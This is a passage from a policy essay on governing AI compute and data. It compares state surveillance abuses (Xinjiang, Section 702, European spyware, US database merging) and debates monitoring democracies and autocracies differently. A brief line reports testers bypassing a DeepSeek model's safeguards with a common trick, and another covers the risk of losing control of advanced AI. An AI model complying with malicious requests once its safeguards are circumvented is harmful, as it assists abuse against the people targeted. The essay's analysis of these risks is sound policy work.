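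The index has only two values, so a country with one pilot scheme counts the same as China. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that this hides China's far higher usage. Feldstein had chosen two values because he thought there was too little information to score how heavily each country used its tools. IPVM also found serious errors in the lists of each country's key suppliers, and Feldstein revised some entries in response. The index also doesn't separate lawful uses from abuses, so it can't be used to test his view that autocracies are more prone to abuse these tools, or that the quality of a country's government matters most.

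Feldstein's updated *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* also covered social media monitoring and found surveillance tools in 97 of 179 countries, 78 of which had facial recognition in public places. The added category may explain part of the increase. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) reports that 52 of the 97 were democracies. The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg, classed 89 countries as democracies and 90 as autocracies for 2021, so roughly 58 percent of democracies and 50 percent of autocracies had documented tools.

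Chinese companies sell surveillance technology to the most countries. In 2019 Feldstein found Chinese technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32, and by 2022 Chinese technology was in more than 80. But many governments buy from both Chinese companies and companies in democracies. Saudi Arabia hired Huawei to build safe cities, the British arms maker BAE to supply internet interception and the Japanese company NEC to provide facial recognition cameras. American and European companies have also sold surveillance tools to China, and some of these reached an organisation in Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs live.

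Buying surveillance technology doesn't guarantee that it works. The Pakistani city of Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but total crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat over the next several years. People whom Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater".

### How the ratings now place the United States

V-Dem and the American nonprofit Freedom House rate political systems every year. In their latest reports, they agree that the United States has become less free but disagree about how much.

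V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 1 on the quality of their elections, their civil liberties, and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the United States a score of 0.79 for 2023 and 0.57 for 2025. The score fell 24 percent in 2025 alone, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem classifies it as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one. The legislature's power over the president declined the most. China remains among the lowest-rated countries.

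Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100, down from 84, and still rates it Free. China has 9 points and Russia 12. The US decline is less than 4 percent, much smaller than the decline V-Dem reports. Both organisations depend on expert judgement and weigh different things, so both figures are less precise than they look. But on either scale the United States is still far closer to other democracies than to China.

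These ratings mostly cover political rights in general, but Freedom House's separate report on the internet pays more attention to surveillance. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) report in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that Freedom House gives the United States 73 points in 2026, just above the boundary between Free and Partly Free. One reason for the score is that federal authorities carried out mass surveillance of online activists. In the previous edition, China and Myanmar tied for the lowest score, with 9 points each.

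Freedom House lost much of its US government funding in 2025. It could no longer work with local researchers in every country the internet report covers, so small changes from the previous year may partly reflect the change in method. Google, one of the largest holders of both compute and data, is among the report's remaining funders.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Indices of this kind can't show why a government buys a tool or what the tool achieves. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues investigated both questions in China. They collected almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. They matched these with 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats that news outlets reported between 2014 and 2020.

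The researchers compared each prefecture, an administrative area below a province, with itself over time. About 18 extra incidents of unrest (one standard deviation) led to roughly 0.7 extra police contracts for facial recognition in the next quarter (about 0.20 standard deviations). The average prefecture had 2.4 incidents and 1.7 such contracts per quarter, so this is a large response to a very large surge. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

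Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, the researchers used the weather, because a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but gives the police no direct reason to buy software. A statistical procedure chose the combinations of 18 weather measures and same-day unrest elsewhere in China that best predicted local unrest. The researchers then measured how purchases responded to the predicted unrest alone, and found a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38. That estimate depends on how the procedure randomly divides the data. Over 100 divisions the median was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate, so the larger figures probably overstate the effect.

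Facial recognition also seems to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually leads to unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more of the technology. AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks made no such difference, which suggests that the reduction came from police use rather than from those prefectures being richer or more modern.

The companies also produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, within two years of their first police contract in an area with recent unrest. Some of these products were for shops and other commercial customers. Companies became three times as likely to begin exporting, though from a low base, as the data include only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies.

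The count of incidents could be incomplete because China controls its media. Beraja and colleagues checked it against records from sources such as Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, and found similar levels. Their main analysis also excludes contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so its results apply less to Xinjiang than to the rest of the country.

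No one has run the same test on a democracy, and there is no estimate of how much facial recognition technology American or European police buy because of protests, or of whether fewer people protest afterwards. Feldstein does describe police in Baltimore using facial recognition to monitor and arrest protesters, so the practice isn't unique to China.

The same team also assembled data on 1,636 facial recognition deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries from 2008 to 2021, according to the summary *China is exporting its AI surveillance state*. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially after unrest at home. The NBER version reports no such bias in imports from the United States.

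Political institutions also tended to weaken in countries that imported Chinese surveillance systems after unrest. This doesn't show that the cameras were responsible, because a government that has decided to crack down may buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom to investigate. For its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' phone app and hired the German security firm Cure53 to help reverse-engineer it.

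Officers used the app to record details such as people's height, blood type, car colour and religious practice. The platform added information from checkpoints, cameras and devices that identify nearby phones. It then flagged behaviour that its designers considered suspicious, most of it legal, such as using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, having little contact with neighbours or installing WhatsApp. Separately, the authorities collected DNA samples, iris scans and fingerprints from residents aged 12 to 65, partly through a free health check program.

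Being flagged could lead to detention. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked government documents known as the China Cables. According to one, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

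Human Rights Watch later analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. It describes a woman whom the system had flagged for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number that belonged to her sister.

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people it detained in the Xinjiang camps. Researchers have used leaked files, satellite images and interviews to estimate the number, and many estimates are around a million or more. The government described the camps as voluntary vocational training against extremism and announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. Official figures compiled by Human Rights Watch indicate that prosecutors charged more than 540,000 people in Xinjiang between 2017 and 2021, though these figures cover all crimes and all ethnic groups.

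Leaks, former detainees and foreign researchers exposed the abuse, and no remedy inside China is known to have worked. There is no public record of a Chinese court ruling against the platform or compensating someone it had wrongly flagged. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Two months later the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 not to debate the findings. The United States restricted exports to Xinjiang police bureaus and eight Chinese technology companies in 2019, but the restrictions gave detainees no way to challenge their cases.

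### Improper searches under Section 702

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. The section let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. The agencies also obtained those foreigners' messages with Americans. FBI agents could search the collection for an American by name or email address if they had good reason to expect to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

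Agents often searched without a valid reason. A 2022 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the surveillance program in secret, describes roughly 278,000 improper searches. Agents looked up 133 people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to foreign influence to justify a search. Justice Department reviewers found the violations, and officials declassified the opinion in May 2023.

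The FBI changed its search software, retrained its staff and required lawyers to approve large batches of searches. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve searches about Americans. A proposal to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House of Representatives in a 212–212 tie.

Official transparency reports count about 3 million searches for Americans' information in 2021, many of them from a single investigation into hacking. The number fell to 119,383 in 2022, 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that widespread improper searching had stopped. But agents had also used a filtering tool to find Americans' messages without recording a search, so the 2024 figure is probably too low.

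Oversight changed the FBI's behaviour but did little for the people whose messages agents had already searched, most of whom never learn of the search. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had collected their messages. In December 2024 a federal judge in New York ruled that agents had violated a defendant's constitutional rights by searching without a warrant, but let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

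### Spyware in Europe

Several European governments have used spyware, which can copy a phone's messages and switch on its microphone, against opponents and journalists. The best-known spyware is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone hacked Polish opposition politician Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, while he ran his party's election campaign. After the opposition won power in 2023, the new prosecutor general reported that Polish agencies had used Pegasus spyware between 2017 and 2022 on 578 people, some of whom were genuine criminal suspects.

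Poland's new government notified some of the targets and opened investigations. In May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland's surveillance law gave people too little protection. Prosecutors also sought to charge the former justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, over matters including the money used to buy Pegasus, but Hungary granted him asylum in January 2026. An election and a court provided a remedy, but it came several years late, and the most senior suspect has not yet been held to account.

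In Greece, Citizen Lab found another product, Predator, on financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis's phone. The European Parliament's technical staff found an attempt to infect the phone of opposition leader Nikos Androulakis. The head of the intelligence service and the prime minister's chief aide resigned in August 2022. Greece's data protection authority identified 87 targets, and the intelligence service had also wiretapped at least 27 of them, but a supreme court prosecutor found no link between the state and the spyware. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four private individuals connected with Predator and suspended their sentences while they appealed.

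Membership of the European Union did not guarantee an effective remedy for people targeted with Pegasus spyware in Hungary. The country's data protection authority investigated the government's use of Pegasus and declared in January 2022 that every case it had examined was lawful.

### Merging American federal databases

For decades American agencies mostly kept their records separate, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricted sharing between them. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos" and give designated officials access to unclassified records. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud. Unions, states and advocacy groups sued, and the results varied by database.

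Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) sought access to Social Security records, which include the earnings, birth dates and bank details of most Americans. A federal judge in Maryland blocked most of that access in April 2025, but the Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June while the case continued. In August the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE had copied records on more than 300 million people to a poorly supervised cloud server. The agency denied that anyone had compromised the data. In January 2026 the government corrected its earlier statements to the court, acknowledging that DOGE staff had shared data through an unapproved outside server and that one staff member had signed an agreement with a group seeking to overturn election results.

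Tax records are an example of data used directly against individuals. In 2025 the immigration enforcement agency ICE asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. A judge in Washington halted the sharing in November. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,700 times by disclosing addresses when ICE had not supplied the required details. That same week an appeals court in a separate case declined to block the agreement behind the transfers. The November order could limit further sharing, but it could not undo what ICE officers had already learned.

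In August 2025, after 20 states sued, a judge in California stopped ICE from using data on those states' enrollees in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. In December he allowed ICE to receive basic details such as addresses, but not medical information.

Some oversight bodies have also lost power. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had reviewed Section 702 in detail. That left the board with too few members to issue new reports.

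### Scale, severity and motive

The American cases involve more people than the Xinjiang case. The Social Security records cover over 300 million people, while Xinjiang has about 26 million residents. But the consequences in Xinjiang were far more severe than in any of the American or European cases. Officials there sent more than 15,000 people to camps after one week of automated alerts. Judged by consequences, the tax transfers are the most serious of the American cases, because ICE wanted the addresses to find people it could deport. Public records do not show how many arrests resulted.

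Remedies also differ greatly. American judges and inspectors stopped or reduced some of the abuses, and Polish voters replaced the government responsible for the abuses there. These remedies were slow and often left the victims with nothing, but people in Xinjiang had no equivalent. The American government's own reviewers counted the FBI's improper searches, while almost everything known about the Xinjiang platform comes from leaks and people who left. Outsiders have therefore probably seen a smaller share of China's abuses, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Democracies keep secrets too, though. Americans learned that the National Security Agency was collecting their phone records in bulk only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the documents in 2013.

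The difference between democracies and autocracies is less clear in how they treat foreigners. In 2024 American agencies targeted nearly 292,000 foreigners under Section 702, few of whom could challenge the surveillance in court. American officials blame China for stealing the personnel records of about 21.5 million people from the US government, a theft discovered in 2015. V-Dem and Freedom House mainly rate how governments treat people at home, so a good score is weak evidence of how a state treats people abroad.

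Motives are harder to establish than conduct. A search log can show that an FBI analyst looked up 19,000 donors, but not whether he misunderstood the rules or wanted to help a rival candidate. In Greece, the spyware and the intelligence service targeted some of the same people, which looks suspicious but doesn't prove who gave the order. The evidence of intent is much stronger for Xinjiang, because the leaked documents include instructions to camp staff to prevent escapes, which contradict the claim that people attended voluntarily.

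Even those documents show only what certain officials intended in 2017. They can't establish what China's leaders would do with far more compute, or whether those leaders would treat people abroad the same way. Past American restraint is also an uncertain guide, because it depended partly on Congress's power over the president, which V-Dem now rates at its lowest in more than a century.

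## Should some political systems be watched more closely than others?

Many people accept that any large holder of compute and data could do harm but still reject equal rules. They point to Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has already used a police database to send thousands of people to camps, and no court, newspaper or voter in China could stop it. They argue that better AI would let it do the same to many more people with fewer officials. If it signed a monitoring agreement, it could hide some of its chips while the United States and its allies declared theirs honestly and lost time to inspections. Under equal rules, the government most likely to abuse AI would then have a better chance of building the best AI first.

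This objection combines four claims:

- Autocracies want to use AI for repression and conquest, and democracies mostly don't.
- Democracies have courts, elections and a free press that limit abuse.
- Democracies would comply with monitoring while autocracies cheated.
- Equal oversight would cost democracies a lead in AI that they need.

The claims support different remedies. Someone who fears cheating wants more inspectors in China, while someone who cares most about preserving the US lead in AI may want fewer in the United States.

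### Amodei's ranking

The best-known ranking of dangerous holders of powerful AI is in Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Like Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, he thinks such AI could replace the soldiers and police who might refuse a dictator's orders. The dictator could also use it to command swarms of armed drones, read everyone's messages, tailor propaganda to each citizen and plan strategy.

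Amodei considers who has the most access to AI, who starts with the most political power and who has a history of repression. He then ranks the holders that worry him, starting with the worst:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that lead in AI, because a few people could use it to get around the safeguards that stop armies and intelligence agencies from turning on their own citizens.
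3. Non-democratic countries with large data centers, because their governments could seize the chips, though most of these countries can't develop leading models themselves.
4. AI companies, because they control data centers and models and can influence many millions of users, though they lack a state's legal powers.

Amodei puts China first on his list because of its political system and its record, though the United States would come first on access to AI alone. He still wants "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", and he thinks outsiders should carefully watch AI companies and their links with governments. His ranking could help inspectors decide where to go first, but it doesn't justify skipping the United States.

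His remedies are much less even-handed. He would not sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centers, but he would arm democracies with AI "carefully and within limits". Anthropic, the company he runs, made a similar case in May in *2028* (2026), a paper on American and Chinese leadership in AI.

Both the author and the publisher have a stake in the answer. Anthropic is one of the companies that would be monitored, and it competes with Chinese developers, who would have fewer chips if governments took its advice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public while winning the commercial race that Amodei wanted to slow. Other companies have profited from similar warnings. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China and won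 large defence contracts in the same period.

Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to prefer evidence from other sources, such as Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling. But that interest doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, and his list includes companies like his own.

### Do autocracies want different things?

The leaked documents from Xinjiang are strong evidence of some Chinese officials' intentions towards people at home, but not towards people abroad. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI.

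His argument about conquest does not depend on intent. He writes that if one country's armed forces controlled a "country of geniuses" and other countries had nothing comparable, it is hard to see how the others could defend themselves. This would be true whichever country it was, so a defence minister in Brazil or Indonesia could apply the same reasoning to the United States.

Rivals are also bad at reading each other's intentions. In September 2026 Amodei published another essay, calling for slower AI development and asking Washington to keep chips from China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. The ministry treated a private citizen's essay as if it were American policy, only months after the American government had fought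 his company in court.

Governments also change. V-Dem's rating of American democracy fell sharply in about the time it takes to build a large data center. If monitors had exempted the United States in 2023 because it was a liberal democracy, then reversed that decision in 2025, they would have had no earlier declarations to compare with the new ones, and much of the new capacity would already have been running.

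A government that has built one system of mass repression is more likely than most to build another, and monitors should take that into account. They would then be judging the government by its record, which they can check, rather than by its political system. They could apply the same test to a democracy that misused its citizens' data.

### Do courts, elections and the press make enough difference?

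The claim about democratic safeguards has better evidence, since American judges and Polish voters stopped some abuses while people in Xinjiang had no comparable remedy. Anthropic was also able to take its dispute with the Defense Department to court, which a Chinese developer probably could not do with the People's Liberation Army.

These safeguards work only when someone finds out about the abuse. AI could make leaks like Edward Snowden's rarer, because a secret program that once needed thousands of analysts might need only a few. More of the relevant computing is also moving to places the public can't see. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on its classified networks.

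Some abuses might be legal. Amodei gives the example of a government that records every conversation held in public places. He thinks this would probably be constitutional in the United States, and until recently it would have been pointless because nobody could listen to all the recordings. AI could transcribe them and work out who opposes the government. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, calls on Congress to stop agencies from buying data in bulk from brokers, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of such powerful AI.

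These safeguards protect foreigners less. The Fudan researchers observe that Anthropic's bans on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons mainly protect Americans and leave foreign intelligence work largely untouched. They cite a Financial Times report that the company sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use a model and design offensive cyber operations. Amodei openly supports using AI to help democracies' intelligence services weaken autocracies from within, so he would not see this as hypocrisy. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* also raises the domestic concern that Palantir, which helps supply Anthropic's models to the government, makes software that immigration officers use to track people down.

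Financial auditors check fewer of a company's transactions when it has good internal controls, but they first test whether the controls work. Monitors could likewise rely more on domestic courts and inspectors where these have recently stopped the government from doing something it wanted to do. A country that met this condition would get lighter checks, but could lose them if its government began to ignore court orders or dismissed the inspectors.

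### Would only democracies comply?

Anthropic's *2028* paper describes several ways Chinese developers have got around American controls. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Some Chinese developers have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

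These cases show that some Chinese companies are good at hiding what they do. They are weaker evidence that Beijing would break an agreement it had signed, because China never agreed to American export controls. At the time, those controls also did not forbid the use of chips in Southeast Asia, as the paper acknowledges.

The Soviet biological weapons program is a more worrying precedent. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. The convention had no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026), Ryan concludes from this history that governments should start designing verification early because it is difficult. A government that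 expects its rival to cheat has more reason to want inspectors inside the rival's data centers.

This reply depends on the inspectors' ability to catch cheats. The Fudan researchers doubt they could, because developers can train models secretly in private data centers and outsiders can hardly see improvements in algorithms. The researchers don't treat this as a problem with one political system. Any company could announce a slowdown and carry on in private, and any state could hide its research.

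The harm from undetected cheating depends on the rule. If the United States and China agreed to stop training larger models and China secretly continued, China could overtake the United States. If they agreed only to declare their chips and China hid some, the United States would lose some secrecy but no computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If China hid that many and the United States declared 15 million, the hidden chips would equal less than 5 percent of the American total. The risk that only one side complies is therefore a strong objection to equal limits on AI development but a much weaker objection to equal reporting.

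### Would equal oversight cost democracies their lead?

In 2024, Amodei set out a strategy called "entente" for democracies to keep their lead in AI. They would form a coalition to secure the supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep key equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use its AI for military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Under this plan, its adversaries would eventually do better by joining the coalition than by competing with it.

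In its *2028* paper, Anthropic estimates that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation. It gives three main reasons for wanting this lead. The country with the best models gets the first chance to use them to break into foreign computer networks. A close race would tempt developers in both countries to release models before making them safe. And Beijing would be more willing to agree to safety measures if it were far behind.

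Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, attacked the entente strategy within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either finishes. He thinks the race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, is a suicide race because developers will probably build it before they know how to control it. A Western rush to lead would also make China hurry, and both would cut corners.

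Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether democracies should race to build the most powerful AI, because one of them thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as humans losing control of the AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that democracies have a 50 percent chance of building it first if they don't race and an 80 percent chance if they do, but that racing raises the risk of whoever builds it losing control from 10 percent to 30 percent. Score a democratic lead with the AI under control at 100 and a loss of control at 0. If a Chinese lead also scores 0, racing is better, with an average score of 56 (0.7 × 0.8 × 100) against 45 (0.9 × 0.5 × 100). If a Chinese lead scores 40, not racing is slightly better, by 63 to 61.6.

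Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. Being a few months ahead on some tasks is not enough to win a war, which also takes factories, energy, engineers and allies. *Against racing to AGI*, co-written by the philosopher Leonard Dung, argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

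Amodei has since moved some way towards his critics, though he still wants the United States to keep its lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that angered Beijing, proposes that leading developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Democracies would then coordinate limits on the pace of development and try to include authoritarian governments as far as they could verify compliance.

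That proposal makes it harder to argue that monitoring itself would lose the race. Anthropic has committed to having the evaluators whether or not its competitors do, so it evidently thinks they won't slow it down too much. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them again among the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in a sequel, along with testing, audits and a speed limit on self-improving AI. A yearly declaration of chips would take far less time than any of these. Even the government order that cut off all Fable 5 users lasted only 18 days, which is short compared with a lead of a year or more.

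Losing secrets is a more serious problem. An evaluator who sits among a developer's engineers will learn how the developer trains its models, and a rival would value that far more than a chip count. Democracies could therefore reasonably refuse Chinese inspectors this kind of access while still declaring how many chips they have and letting someone count them.

Researchers in China see the pursuit of a lead in AI as an obstacle to safety. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, worries that by discussing AI only as a contest, the two countries may miss one of their few remaining chances to cooperate. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing institute where Xiao Qian works, treating China only as a rival may be popular in Washington but leaves less room for cooperation on shared risks. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen whom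 Stan quotes, argues that once people describe AI as deciding the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Americans have long described Huawei in much the same way.

Chinese scholars can't freely criticise their own security agencies, so their silence about Xinjiang is weak evidence of what they think. The Chinese response also isn't uniformly hostile. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how an influential WeChat account posted a faithful and earnest summary of Amodei's January essay the day after he published it.

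A lead for democracies would also leave most people out. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have about 1.1 billion inhabitants, less than a seventh of the world's population. Ryan, answering Amodei's June essay, points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people in every country, and that many developing countries have weak hospitals and poor cyber defences. He thinks that monitors need to see risks that may lie outside the countries they trust, and that governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, adds that splitting the world into rival technology blocs would raise costs for everyone.

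Amodei would admit less democratic countries to his coalition if they met its standards, and he hopes that the whole world will eventually join. But the first members would have written those standards, and countries that had not yet joined would have no say over them and no right to see how members used their chips.

### The same disclosure, with restrictions that depend on conduct

One compromise would require the same disclosures from every holder of compute or data above the threshold, but base restrictions on what a holder had done. Each holder would tell a monitor what it holds, who uses it and which governments can give orders about it, and would let the monitor check. A restricted holder could lose, for example, its licence to buy chips, access to a foreign cloud service or permission to receive another country's data.

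Suppose a private company in Texas and a state-owned one in Inner Mongolia each declare 200,000 H100-equivalents. If the Texan company's electricity use suggests that it has 300,000, it is inspected and perhaps fined. If the Inner Mongolian company is running a system that picks people for detention without trial, its foreign suppliers have to stop selling it chips. The American export restrictions of 2019 over Xinjiang worked roughly this way. General controls on selling advanced chips to China are different because they affect Chinese hospitals as well as the police.

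The compromise deals best with cheating, because a false declaration is itself misconduct and would bring more inspections. It also takes account of courts and elections, as long as monitors judge them by whether they have restrained the government. This is fairer than relying on a label. V-Dem classifies India as an autocracy and Freedom House calls it partly free, so under a rule for "autocracies" the treatment of 1.4 billion people could depend on which organisation the monitor consulted.

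Judging governments by their record only partly answers the worry about intent, because a government could behave well until it had enough AI to ignore everyone else. Equal disclosure would at least let other countries see its capacity growing. To stop that growth, they would need limits that applied before any misconduct.

The compromise does not satisfy people who think democracies must stay ahead. They would deny China the chips however well its developers behave, because the aim is to keep it behind. The United States could combine such a ban with equal disclosure, but then China would have little reason to take part, because it would have to reveal its smuggled chips and get no legal ones in return.

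### Which conduct should count

Evidence of conduct is a fair basis for closer scrutiny if outsiders can check it, if the same act counts equally against every holder and if a holder can improve its standing by behaving better. Several kinds of evidence would pass this test:

| Raises scrutiny | Lowers scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Declarations that don't match electricity use or chip sales | Several years of declarations that inspectors have confirmed |
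| Detaining or deporting people on the basis of data without a fair hearing | Courts that rule against the government, and a government that obeys |
| Dismissing inspectors or punishing people who report abuse | Independent evaluators who can publish what they find |
| Refusing visits that other holders accept | Telling victims what happened and compensating them |

China would face much closer scrutiny on this basis, mainly because of Xinjiang. The United States would also face scrutiny for its tax agency's unlawful disclosures and the weakening of its surveillance board, but its court rulings and the fall in FBI searches for Americans' information would count in its favor.

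A company's record can differ from its government's. Anthropic's *2028* paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. An American government test found that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Those results are a reason to look harder at DeepSeek and the ten developers that published nothing, but not at the other three.

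Judging by conduct is biased against open societies, because they uncover more of their own misconduct, as the Justice Department did at the FBI. If every disclosure brought more inspections, agencies would learn to stop recording their violations. Aviation regulators faced the same problem, and in the United States a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. Monitors could treat self-reported violations more leniently than leaked ones, and could count a holder's refusal to allow any inspection as evidence against it.

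## How do existing laws treat domestic and foreign holders?

Most existing laws on compute and data are either nationality-neutral, applying to any holder that reaches a certain size or carries out a certain activity, or country-specific, applying because of a holder's home country or its ties to a named country. Few are based on a holder's past conduct. The European Union mostly writes neutral rules, while the United States mostly writes country-specific ones and dropped its main neutral reporting duty for compute in January 2025. China has some of both.

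### European rules based on size

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that total or learning that it will. A developer from outside the EU has the same duty if it offers the model there. At its peak speed in March 2025, xAI's Colossus supercomputer could have reached the threshold in about 14 hours.

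The Commission learns more about the model than about the company. The developer must record how much compute, time and energy the training took, test the model for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests and order a developer to withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. But developers don't have to declare how many chips they have, and a company that rents out a million chips without training a model doesn't have to notify the Commission. The act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it largely doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

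The EU's energy efficiency rules create something close to a register of compute. The operator of any data center in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough to power roughly 400 H100s, must report its electricity use, water use and server capacity every year. The duty is the same for domestic and foreign operators, whether Amazon, a French bank or a Saudi fund. Officials wanted the figures for energy policy, so operators do not have to report who rents the machines or what for. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

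The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is mainly about platforms and their data. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it passes two size tests:

- It has had €7.5 billion of turnover in the EU in each of the last three years, or is worth at least €75 billion.
- One of its services, such as a search engine or an app store, has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.

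Gatekeepers must give the Commission an audited description of how they profile consumers and tell it about planned takeovers of other digital companies. They may not combine a person's data from different services without consent. The Commission can fine them up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million because users who did not want their data combined had to pay for a subscription. Later that year it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers even though they did not meet the threshold for user numbers.

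By May 2024 the Commission had named seven gatekeepers. Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft are American, ByteDance is Chinese, and Booking runs its main website from Amsterdam but has an American parent. Jim Jordan, chair of the US House Judiciary Committee, complained to the Commission in February 2025 that the law appeared to target American companies. Commissioners Teresa Ribera and Henna Virkkunen replied that the same criteria apply wherever a company has its headquarters. The dispute now extends to other EU laws. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining a challenge by the social network X to a fine under the EU's transparency rules.

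The commissioners' reply is accurate, but the legislators who set the thresholds knew which companies would exceed them. Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the DMA, told the Financial Times in 2021 that the law should focus on the biggest companies and should not include a European one just to please President Joe Biden. A compute threshold would draw the same complaint, since five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Regulators would have a better answer if they could tie the threshold to a particular harm.

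### Meta and TikTok under EU data-transfer law

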